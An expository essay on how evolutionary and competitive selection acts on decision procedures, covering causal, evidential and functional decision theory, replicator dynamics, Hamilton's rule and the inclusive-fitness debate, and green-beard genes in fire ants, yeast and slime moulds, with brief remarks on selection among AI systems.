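# Evolutionary and competitive selection of decision procedures among interacting agents

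## Decision procedures and how selection acts on them

A decision procedure is the rule by which an agent turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. Since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, philosophers have argued about which procedure is rational for an agent whose partners resemble it or can predict it. Evolutionary theory offers another way to compare procedures. Agents that follow different procedures interact in one population, those with higher payoffs reproduce more, and the comparison is based on which procedures remain. The result depends heavily on who meets whom and on how much each agent can tell about its partner. Depending on the setting, one procedure may take over, several may coexist, or all may earn the same payoff.

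### Two copies of one program

Suppose two copies of a program, running on unconnected machines, play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each copy knows the payoffs and knows that the other runs the same code.

A copy could rate its options by what they cause. Let q be the probability that its partner cooperates. The machines are separate, so nothing the copy does can change q. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q for any q.

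A copy could also rate its options by what they are evidence for. Identical programs with identical inputs produce identical outputs, so a copy should expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, which puts cooperating ahead by 2. In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating here is auspicious but not efficacious, because it is evidence that the partner will cooperate too but doesn't influence what the partner does.

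The disagreement arises even when the copies are imperfect. If the partner makes the same choice with probability m, the evidential value of cooperating is 3m and that of defecting is m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating has the higher value when m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a version with prison terms, in which the partner is 80% likely to make the same choice. The expected sentence is 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 years for confessing, yet confessing still shortens the sentence whatever the partner does.

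### Causal, evidential, functional and precommitted agents

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on that act being chosen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) formalises the difference. For a decision D, a particular act d, the agent's observations o and utility U, an EDT agent maximises E(U | D = d, o), while a CDT agent maximises E(U | do(D = d), o). Here "do" means that something outside the agent sets the act. The act then no longer depends on the character that would normally produce it, so it is no longer evidence of how similar agents behave.

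Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anyone runs or predicts that function. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both copies compute the same function, so an FDT agent compares the outcome if both cooperate with the outcome if both defect, and cooperates. It defects against a partner who chooses on unrelated grounds. MacDermott and colleagues write FDT's objective as E(U | do(R = r)), where R is the agent's whole rule for responding to observations. The formula omits the observation o, and this omission matters later.

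Evidential, causal and functional decision theory (EDT, CDT and FDT) all maximise expected utility. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) explains that they differ in what an agent revises when it imagines acting differently. An EDT agent revises everything that correlates with the act. A CDT agent revises only the act and its effects. An FDT agent also revises other runs and predictions of its own decision function, but not things that are merely correlated with the act.

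EDT and FDT differ in a case without copies or predictors, in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking but smoking itself is harmless. The textbook chapter sets the chance of cancer at 80% given smoking and 20% given abstinence, the pleasure of smoking at 1 and the harm of cancer at 10. Smoking then has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2, so an EDT agent abstains, giving up the pleasure without becoming any healthier. CDT and FDT agents smoke. Defenders of EDT answer that the agent already feels the craving, so smoking gives no further evidence about the gene. If they are right, EDT agents smoke too.

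FDT has its own weakness, which is that nobody has a worked-out theory of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap that people manage to get around in practice. MacDermott and colleagues take it more seriously because we cannot yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn the probabilities it needs.

A precommitted agent carries out a policy it adopted in advance, even when deviating would be better at the moment of choice. Newcomb's problem shows why an agent might want such a policy. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. If the agent trusts the predictor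 at 95%, the evidential expected value is 950,000 dollars for taking one box and 51,000 dollars for taking both. Causally, taking both is better by 1,000 dollars, because nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put the million in one of them if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box *upon seeing it full*. EDT agents now take both boxes, as CDT agents do, because once they see the million, taking one box gives them no further evidence about whether it is there, and taking both gains them an extra 1,000. An FDT agent still takes one box, because it evaluates its decision rule without first conditioning on what it sees. A precommitted agent does the same if it adopted its policy before the prediction.

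| Agent | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | defects | two boxes | two boxes |
| EDT | cooperates | one box | two boxes |
| FDT | cooperates | one box | one box |
| Precommitted, with a policy chosen for its causal effects | defects, unless it committed before the copying | one box | one box |

The conditional entry depends on whether the agent binds itself before or after copying. If two copies already exist, binding one has no effect on the other, so defection remains the better policy on causal grounds. If the agent binds itself before anyone copies it, both copies carry the commitment, and cooperation becomes the better policy.

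In the transparent version with a 99% accurate predictor, CDT and EDT agents nearly always find the second box empty and average 11,000 dollars. FDT and precommitted agents average 990,010 dollars.

Whether this counts against CDT is an old dispute. Defenders of CDT reply that one-boxers are richer because they were given better options, not because they chose well. The textbook chapter compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but didn't get rich by flying business class. This reply may be right about rationality, but one-boxers still end up with more money, and if agents with more money are copied more often, one-boxers will multiply.

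### How payoffs turn into shares

Evolutionary game theory models that multiplication. An agent's fitness is the payoff that determines how fast its type spreads. Fitness often depends on what other agents do, which biologists call frequency dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the idea to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of the sex ratio. When males are scarce, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female, and the advantage reverses when females are scarce, so the ratio settles near one to one.

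The standard equation is the replicator dynamics. Let x be the share of a type in the population, f its fitness and F the average fitness of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x(f − F).

A type's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. In the version for separate generations, a type's share in the next generation is its current share multiplied by f/F, where f is what the type earns and F is the population average.

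Suppose a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma from above, with 90% always cooperating and 10% always defecting. Agents pair at random, and payoffs are the only source of fitness. A cooperator meets another cooperator nine times in ten, so it earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 on average. A defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. In the next generation, cooperators make up 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or about 84%, and defectors make up 16%. Cooperators are down to 48% after four generations and below 1% after eight. Defectors earn more than cooperators in every generation, but as they spread, the average payoff falls from 2.89 to about 1.02.

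The fitness gap in this example is 1 + p, where p is the share of cooperators. This matches the causal calculation for the two copies, with p in place of q, because random pairing makes an agent's type independent of its partner's, just as a CDT agent treats its act as independent of its partner's act. When agents tend to meet others of their own type, expected fitness follows the evidential formula instead, as Brian Skyrms showed in 1994.

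Ethan Akin generalised the result in 1980. He proved that under the replicator dynamics, any strategy that does strictly worse than some alternative against every opponent disappears in the long run, provided that all strategies are present at the start. Without that condition, a population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way, because the replicator equation only changes the shares of strategies that are already present. The result also depends on random pairing. In simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May, players on a grid meet only their neighbours, and for some payoffs cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely even though defection is still the better reply to any given neighbour.

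To ask whether a population can resist newcomers, theorists use the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in 1973. Write π(a, b) for the payoff of a against b. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if two conditions hold for every alternative m:

- π(s, s) ≥ π(m, s): a rare mutant does no better against the residents than the residents do against each other.
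- If those payoffs are equal, then π(s, m) > π(m, m): the residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is stable by the first condition alone, since a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while the defectors earn 1. The second condition deals with mutants that at first earn as much as everyone else. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both play A and 1 each otherwise, and everyone plays B. A single A mutant earns the same as everyone else, so selection does not remove it. Once two A players meet, they earn more than the rest, and A can spread. Everyone playing B is a Nash equilibrium, because no single player gains by switching, but B is not evolutionarily stable.

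Selection can preserve a mix of strategies. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource. Hawks fight until injury or victory, while Doves retreat from Hawks and share with each other. If the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff, an injury subtracts 4, and h is the share of Hawks, then a Hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a Dove earns 1 − h. Hawks earn more than Doves when h is below one half and less when it is above, so the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. In other games, two strategies may earn the same against each other and against themselves. Their shares then change by chance, which is called neutral drift, even while selection eliminates all other strategies.

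### Endorsing a procedure and copying it

A procedure that gets more than its rivals is not necessarily the one an agent should have. Selection favors whichever procedure leaves more copies, and an agent thinking it over might endorse a different one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct decision theory should, on reflection, endorse its own use. CDT fails this test. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem next week would rewrite itself to take one box, provided the predictor has not yet made its prediction. If the predictor has already filled the boxes, the agent would leave itself unchanged and take both. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that cultivating a disposition to take one box can be rational even though taking one box is not.

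Selection can favour a procedure that nobody would endorse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards exactly those agents that pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They dismiss the case as unfair because it rewards the procedure itself, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she foresees. That objection is reasonable as a point about rationality, but a population living under such a predictor would still fill up with alphabetical choosers. Selection can also fail to produce a procedure that agents would prefer to their own. The members of a CDT population might all wish they were one-boxers, but none will become one if they cannot rewrite themselves and no mutant appears.

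The two questions also involve different standards. A reflecting agent judges procedures by its own goals, while selection favors procedures with higher fitness, which need not match anything the agent wants.

In ordinary cases selection acts only on behaviour and its payoffs, so it favours neither of two procedures that always act alike, however different their reasoning. In a population that meets only opaque-box Newcomb problems, CDT agents decline, while EDT and FDT agents earn the same and their relative shares drift. A program that takes one box by rote would do as well as either. If the boxes become transparent, EDT agents earn only as much as CDT agents. If partners always choose on unrelated grounds, CDT, EDT and FDT agents all defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and selection favours none of them unless one procedure needs more resources to run. The survival of a type is therefore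 evidence about how it acts in the situations its ancestors met, and much weaker evidence about how it reasons.

### What counts as selection

Breeding is the original form of selection. Organisms with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit their traits. Imitation can produce the same mathematics. Karl Schlag proved in 1998 that the replicator dynamics arise when each person compares earnings with someone picked at random and, if the other earned more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Training by reward is also a form of selection, in which the population is the different ways one model might respond. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a replicator-style equation for a common method of training language models.

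Developers and buyers select among whole systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the development of a single organism, and people's decisions to use, copy or ban a model to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. AI systems need computing power as organisms need food, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that humans for now decide which systems receive it, and so which lineages grow.

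*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates consumers who choose AI assistants by imitation. Each of 512 users has an assistant that plays a social dilemma, using a strategy written by one of three language models under either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. Users can't see the strategies, but they tend to copy the model and instruction of peers with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions across three games, and welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the range from worst to best possible. In groups of four, 40% of users ended up with collective instructions in a public goods game and 56% in a game about a shared resource. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups consist entirely of cooperative assistants by chance, and that their high payoffs attract imitators.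 The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, so it is better evidence of the direction of selection pressure than of what real customers will do.

Unlike these users, developers can look inside a system before deciding whether to build on it. If a developer rejects a program because of how it reasons, regardless of what it earned, then fitness depends partly on the decision procedure. The developer may then keep one of two programs that act alike and reject the other.

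## Hamilton's rule from 1964: when helping relatives and copies spreads

Cooperators died out in the worked example above because agents paired at random, so defectors received as much help as cooperators did. Many animals, however, live among relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. R. A. Fisher saw in 1930 how this could matter for insects that taste bad. Such an insect usually dies while teaching a predator to avoid its kind, so the taste seems not to benefit the insect itself, but it protects any siblings living in the same brood. As Frank (2013) recounts in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, Fisher counted protecting a sibling as worth half as much as protecting the insect itself, and noted that the whole brood, which may be large, is protected.

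The biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this reasoning into a general condition in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). A heritable tendency to help others spreads if

rb > c.

Here c is the fitness that the helper loses, b is the fitness that the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the same heritable trait. Hamilton first calculated r from family trees as the expected fraction of genes that two relatives share by common descent. This fraction is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. An animal should therefore give its life to save more than two brothers or more than eight cousins. J. B. S. Haldane supposedly made the same calculation earlier as a joke, which Birch and Okasha (2015) repeat in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*.

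### Deriving the rule

Suppose that agents interact in pairs and inherit a tendency either to help or not to help. Helping costs the helper c and gives its partner b, whatever the partner does. Let w be the fitness of an agent that neither gives nor receives help. On average,

- a helper's fitness is w − c + b × P(partner helps | agent helps);
- a non-helper's fitness is w + b × P(partner helps | agent does not help).

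Subtracting the second from the first shows that helpers do better when

b × [P(partner helps | agent helps) − P(partner helps | agent does not help)] > c.

The difference in brackets is r. Skyrms (2002) arrives at this form of the rule in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*. Economists later used the same difference, for rare mutants, as their index of assortativity.

Let x be the share of helpers in the population. A stranger helps with probability x whatever the agent does, so r is zero. In the simplest kind of inheritance, each child copies the trait from one of two unrelated parents at random. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and match. Otherwise they copy different parents, and the sibling is a helper with probability x. Clones always match. The last column below gives a helper's advantage over a non-helper when b is 3 and c is 1.

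| Partner | Chance that a helper's partner helps | Chance that a non-helper's partner helps | r | Helper's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | x | x | 0 | −1 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 + 3x/4 | 3x/4 | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 + x/2 | x/2 | 1/2 | +0.5 |
| Clone | 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 |

Even a program with a million copies has an r of zero if those copies meet each other no more often than other programs meet them. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the chance that two partners carry identical copies of the relevant gene and Q̄ is the chance that two random members of the population do. If partners match 60% of the time, r is 0.5 when random pairs match 20% of the time and zero when random pairs also match 60% of the time.

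Individuals can have a high r without being kin. In 1970 Hamilton redefined relatedness as a regression coefficient, the slope that predicts the recipient's genes from the actor's. By 1975 he saw kinship as only one source of the correlation that altruism requires. In other examples of his that Frank quotes, altruists may recognise one another, or a gene for altruism may also affect which habitat its bearers choose. The rule therefore applies to any heritable way of choosing, including a decision procedure that a program passes to its copies.

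Animals that can tell relatives from strangers can do better still by helping only when r is high enough. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton cites the herring gull, whose chicks begin to wander within days of hatching. Parents accept strange chicks for the first two or three days but drive them away by the end of the first week. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days, while noddies, terns that nest in trees, never do. Hamilton admitted that other evidence fit less neatly. For example, emperor penguins that have lost their own chicks eagerly foster strange ones.

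Hamilton summed up his principle by writing that an animal will "seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to how closely they are related to it. The word "seem" matters because selection acts on what the animal does, whatever its motive.

### The siblings' dilemma and Skyrms's correction

In 1971 Hamilton applied the idea to a prisoner's dilemma between siblings. Each player earns 2 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 1. Hamilton added to each player's payoff a fraction r of the partner's payoff, here one half. With this addition, a player gets 3 against a defector and 4.5 against a cooperator whether it cooperates or defects, so it no longer has an incentive to defect.

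Skyrms applied the same method to clones, with a higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Since clones have a relatedness r of 1, each player adds its partner's full payoff to its own.

| Game and choice | Payoff against a defector | Payoff against a cooperator | Recipe's value against a defector | Recipe's value against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings, defect | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
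| Siblings, cooperate | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Clones, defect | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Clones, cooperate | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Clones only ever meet their own type, so cooperators always earn 3, defectors always earn 2, and cooperation should take over. Under the recipe's values for clones, however, selection should maintain a mixture with two thirds cooperators, because each action is better when most others take the opposite one.

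The recipe counts some of the help twice. When two siblings cooperate, each earns a base of 2, minus 1 for the help it gives, plus 2 for the help it receives, for a total of 3. Adding half of the sibling's 3 to the player's own 3 counts both the help the player received and half of the help it gave. It also counts half of the sibling's base payoff, which the player did not affect.

Hamilton's 1964 definition avoids this error by subtracting the help an agent receives and adding r times the help it gives. When two siblings cooperate, each earns 3, which becomes 3 − 2 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as a defector's value. Counting payoffs directly gives the same result. If cooperators are rare, a cooperator's sibling cooperates half the time, so cooperators average ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, while defectors meet defectors and earn 2.

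The double counting did no harm among siblings because cooperating in that game always costs 1 and gives the partner 2. The surplus is then the same for both choices and cancels when they are compared. In the clones' game, cooperating with a defector costs 1 and gives the partner 5, while cooperating with a cooperator costs 4 and gives the partner 2, so the error no longer cancels. The recipe's two highest values, the 8s, also come from pairing a cooperator with a defector, which never happens among clones.

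Skyrms traces the mistake to multiplying relatedness by whole payoffs instead of differences between payoffs. His corrected formula starts with what a type would earn under random pairing, then adds the type's excess chance of meeting itself multiplied by the difference between its payoff against its own type and its payoff against the other. If nearly all the clones cooperate, cooperators would meet cooperators even under random pairing, so they earn 3 and need no adjustment. A rare defector would earn 7 under random pairing, but it always meets its own copy, so the adjustment is 1 × (2 − 7) = −5 and its fitness is 2.

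### Help given and help received

Hamilton's 1964 paper counts fitness in two ways. Neighbour-modulated fitness is an agent's own reproductive success, including its neighbours' effects on it. Inclusive fitness leaves out those effects and adds the agent's effects on its neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness, r. Birch and Okasha illustrate the difference with an animal that has three neighbours and loses c by helping. If each neighbour gives it a benefit b, its neighbour-modulated fitness is a baseline − c + 3b. If it gives each of them b, its inclusive fitness is the baseline − c + 3rb.

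An individual's neighbour-modulated fitness differs from its inclusive fitness, but selection depends on the gap between types. In the helping game, a helper's average neighbour-modulated fitness is w − c + b[r + (1 − r)x], and a non-helper's is w + b(1 − r)x. Their average inclusive fitnesses are w − c + rb and w. The two measures differ only by b(1 − r)x, the help that both types receive equally, so helpers are ahead by rb − c on either measure.

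The two methods agree only if the effects add together and each has a single identifiable source, because inclusive fitness credits each effect to the agent that caused it. Neighbour-modulated fitness doesn't require this attribution, so it is easier to use when, for example, a parasite influences its host's behaviour. Hamilton thought inclusive fitness was simpler, but Birch and Okasha report that theorists increasingly prefer neighbour-modulated fitness for practical modelling.

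Inclusive fitness still has the advantage of depending on what the agent itself does. A biologist can put herself in an animal's place and ask which act would increase its inclusive fitness. With neighbour-modulated fitness, she can ask only which traits tend to go with good treatment by others. This difference is close to the one between causal and evidential decision theory, which Skyrms examined in 1994.

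### The dispute since 2010

In *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked the whole framework and wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". In eusocial species, such as ants, most colony members raise the young of others instead of breeding. Wilson had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's theory, as Woodford (2019) notes in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*. In 2011, 137 researchers signed a reply accusing the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory, and other defenders argued that the rule needs no restrictive assumptions.

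Birch and Okasha show that the two sides meant different rules. In the special version, b and c are fixed payoffs in a model, and the rule is exact only if those payoffs are additive, that is, if an act has the same cost and benefit whatever the partner does. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson were right that this often fails. In the general version, which David Queller formulated in 1992, b and c are coefficients from the regression that best fits the fitness of everyone in the population. This version always gives the right direction of change, as the defenders said.

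The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, is a test case for each version of the rule. Cooperating costs 1 and gives 4 when the partner defects, but it costs 2 and gives 3 when the partner cooperates. If r is 0.4 and x is the share of cooperators, cooperators average 1.2 + 1.8x and defectors average 1 + 2.4x, so selection brings cooperators to one third of the population and keeps them there. The special rule wrongly predicts that cooperation will take over if we use the first pair of numbers, since 0.4 × 4 is more than 1, and that it will die out if we use the second, since 0.4 × 3 is less than 2.

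The general rule correctly predicts the direction of change at every frequency of cooperators, but only because its benefit and cost terms change with that frequency. When cooperators are rare, the regression gives a benefit of about 3.71 and a cost of 1.29, so rb exceeds c. When nearly everyone cooperates, the benefit falls to 3.29 and the cost rises to 1.71, so rb is less than c. Calculating these values requires already knowing how well each type is doing.

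Critics conclude that the general rule explains nothing. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, concedes that it makes no predictions and compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election by winning more than 269 electoral votes. He also accepts that its coefficients need not be causes. Critics give the example of a "hanger-on" trait that leads animals to seek out partners of high fitness. The regression yields a positive b, as though the trait were helping, even though it contributes nothing to anyone's fitness.

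Birch still defends the general rule as a way to organise explanations. If a trait reduces its bearer's lifetime reproduction and spreads anyway, then either something is directing its benefits towards other bearers or a process other than selection, such as chance, is at work. This helps researchers know what to look for, but not which cause is present.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that being always true cannot be a reason to prefer the general rule, because many other rules are always true in the same way. Even a rule with no term for relatedness gets the direction right if one recalculates c to absorb all the effects of partners. Van Veelen's test is whether the terms stay constant as the population changes. The dilemma above passes if one adds a third term to the rule, for the interaction between two cooperators, as Queller had proposed in 1985.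 Cooperation then has a constant cost of 1, a constant benefit of 4 and an interaction effect of −1, and it spreads if

4r − [r + (1 − r)x] > 1.

With r at 0.4, this is true until x reaches one third. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the approach but cautions that it too describes a change already known in advance. This caution is fair when the rule is fitted to data, but when the payoffs and the pattern of meetings are known beforehand, as in this game, the three-term rule predicts the outcome.

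The debate over insect colonies has been less productive, though neither side disputes that selection among relatives occurs. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) found that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insight into eusociality. They also reported that the critics had clarified that relatedness does matter, and that the 2010 paper had asked what else matters when relatedness is high and constant. Queller and colleagues thought this was already obvious from Hamilton's rule. Nowak and Allen (2015) replied in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* that their opponents had modelled hypothetical effects with no bearing on real colonies.

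*Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* defends inclusive fitness but accepts that it is undefined to the extent that effects are strictly non-additive. Birch gives the example of an alarm call that reveals the caller's position to a predator. Callers then benefit less from other animals' calls, so the value of a call depends on whether its recipient also calls. Birch defends the approximation on the grounds that evolution often proceeds by small steps. If a mutant is more likely to call than the rest by a tiny amount δ, its effects on itself and its neighbours are proportional to δ, while the non-additive interaction between two mutants is proportional to δ² and small enough to ignore.

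Hamilton's rule can also work when selection is strong, provided that the payoffs are additive. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports an experiment with evolving robots in which the 1964 rule always predicted when altruism would evolve. Selection was not weak and the robots' genes interacted, but the costs and benefits of helping were additive. Competition between whole decision procedures often has neither weak selection nor additive payoffs. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, CDT and EDT agents choose entirely different acts rather than differing by a small δ, and the payoffs are not additive. Predicting which type will spread then requires the full payoffs and each type's share of the population, as well as r.

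## Green beards, secret handshakes and mimics

Relatedness in Hamilton's sense requires only that help goes to other carriers of the trait for helping, whether or not they are family. In the second part of his 1964 paper, Hamilton imagined a gene, or a cluster of genes inherited as a unit, that could produce this by itself. It would give its carriers a visible mark, make them notice the mark in others, and make them help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins gave the idea its name in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where the carriers grow green beards and are kind to others who have them. The gene spreads even when the carriers are strangers with nothing else in common.

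The obvious threat is a mimic, an individual that grows the beard but doesn't help. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) calls it a falsebeard.

### Bearers, mimics and plain defectors

Suppose that agents meet in random pairs and start with a payoff of 1. Helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Bearers show the mark and help any partner who shows it. Mimics show the mark and never help. Plain defectors do neither. If g is the share of bearers and m the share of mimics, the average payoffs are:

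- bearer: 1 + 3g − (g + m) = 1 + 2g − m
- mimic: 1 + 3g
- plain defector: 1

Without mimics, bearers outscore defectors by 2g, so their share grows however rare they are. Gardner and West write this advantage in general form as p(b − c), where p is the bearers' share. Growth is slow at first because rare bearers seldom meet each other. Under the replicator dynamics for separate generations, bearers take nearly fifty generations to go from 1% to 10% of the population, but only eleven more to reach 98%.

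Now suppose that mimics turn up when the population consists of 98% bearers, 1% mimics and 1% plain defectors.

| Generations since mimics arrived | Bearers | Mimics | Bearer's payoff | Mimic's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 2.95 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | 2.87 | 3.87 |
| 10 | 83% | 17% | 2.49 | 3.49 |
| 15 | 39% | 61% | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| 17 | 13% | 87% | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 19 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.01 | 1.01 |

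A mimic receives as much help as a bearer but gives none, so in any mixture of the three types its payoff is higher by g + m, which is the amount a bearer loses by helping one partner multiplied by the share of partners who show the mark. By the end, the average payoff has fallen from 2.94 to about 1, its level before the first bearer appeared.

Hamilton's rule accounts for both the rise and the fall if r is calculated for the right pairs. David Queller argued in 1984 that green beards fall outside the rule, because average relatedness is zero in a population that mixes at random. Gardner and West answer that r should cover only the partners who receive help. In the earlier formula, r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), Q is the chance that a recipient of help is a bearer and Q̄ is the bearers' share of the population. Without mimics, every recipient is a bearer, so r is 1. When mimics and defectors each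 make up 1%, r is about 0.5, and since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1, bearers still gain slightly. One generation later, defectors have shrunk to 0.3%, r is 0.2, and bearers begin to decline. Once the last defector has gone, r is zero, because everyone wears the mark and helping those who wear it is the same as helping at random.

Once the mimics have taken over, the population is full of beards but nobody helps. Mimics and plain defectors then get the same payoff, so their shares drift, unless growing the beard lowers the payoff, in which case the plain defectors return. A new green-beard type can spread through either population, but it needs a different marker from the old one.

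### Real cases in ants, yeast and slime moulds

Biologists long doubted that such genes existed. In 1998, *Selfish genes*, by Keller and Ross, reported one in the red fire ant. A gene called *Gp-9* has two variants, B and b, and in colonies with several queens, every egg-laying queen carries one of each. Keller and Ross took young queens out of their colonies for three days, then put them back. Workers attacked 55 of 90 BB queens aged 7 to 10 days and 10 of 11 slightly older ones. They attacked none of the roughly 600 Bb queens. When the researchers didn't stop the attacks, all 50 queens died within 15 minutes.

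Of the attackers, 82.5% carried b, compared with 59.3% of workers generally. Carriers were no more aggressive towards ants of another species, so general aggressiveness doesn't explain the difference. The mark appears to be a smell, since nestmates killed four of ten workers that Keller and Ross had rubbed against BB queens, but none of ten that they had rubbed against Bb queens.

This green beard harms non-carriers instead of helping carriers, but it spreads for a similar reason. A colony's output depends mostly on how many workers it has, so killing the BB queens leaves more of that output to the Bb queens. The b variant would presumably have taken over long ago if females with two copies of it didn't die early.

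Hamilton guessed that a green beard would need "something like a supergene", as Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues (2024) recall in *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*. A supergene is a set of neighbouring genes that are inherited together, and *Gp-9* is in one. *Evolution of Olfactory Functions on the Fire Ant Social Chromosome* puts the supergene's length at 13 million DNA letters. Sexual reproduction normally shuffles genes, and would soon produce queens with the right smell whose worker offspring spare everyone. Shuffling cannot separate the smell from the killing behaviour when the genes for both are in the supergene. A mutation inside the supergene still could, so the ants' mark is hard but not impossible to forge.

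In brewer's yeast, the mark and the help are closer to being the same trait. The gene *FLO1* produces a surface protein that binds to sugar chains on other cells' walls, so carriers stick together in clumps of thousands. In *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation*, Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues (2008) found that clumping slowed growth more than fourfold, and that making the protein reduced fitness by about 3% even when they chemically prevented clumping. But over a hundred times as many clumped cells as unclumped cells survived peroxide or an antifungal drug, because the outer cells shield the inner ones.

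Cells without active *FLO1* can get into the clumps, though not easily. In a mixture of naturally occurring strains, they made up 32% of the clumped cells, while fewer than 2% of the *FLO1* cells were left outside. When Smukalla and colleagues repeatedly treated mixed cultures of laboratory yeast with the antifungal, the *FLO1* cells' share rose each time. They also found that *FLO1* mattered more than the rest of the genome in determining which cells clumped together. When they put the gene into a different species of yeast, its cells clumped in equal numbers with brewer's yeast that had the gene active and largely excluded brewer's yeast that did not.

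The likely explanation is that two *FLO1* cells grip each other, whereas a cell without the protein is held from one side only. Making the protein is the contribution, so a mimic can't get the stronger bond without contributing. Cells that don't make the protein can still freeload, but they cling on weakly.

Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, tested whether a few freeloaders could invade, which a culture that starts with equal numbers doesn't show. They used *gsf2*, a gene that causes similar clumping in a distantly related yeast, and mixed one non-carrier with every hundred carriers. In acid, which clumping protects against, the non-carriers' share fell. In ordinary conditions it stayed near 1%, so clumping kept freeloaders from spreading but didn't remove them. Eight of 36 strains from around the world had apparently broken copies of the gene, which suggests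 that carrying it is not always an advantage in nature.

A third case is the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose cells live alone until they gather into a fruiting body, where some die to form a stalk and the rest become spores. The gene *csA* makes an adhesion protein that binds to copies of itself on other cells. In *Single-gene greenbeard effects in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (2003), Queller, Ponte and colleagues mixed normal cells with cells whose *csA* they had disabled. The normal cells behaved more altruistically, yet the disabled cells were under-represented in the fruiting body because they had nothing on their surface for the protein to bind to. Nearly the whole species now carries a working copy. Gardner and West point out that a successful helpful green beard becomes this common, which makes such genes hard to find because the help looks indiscriminate once everyone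 has the mark.

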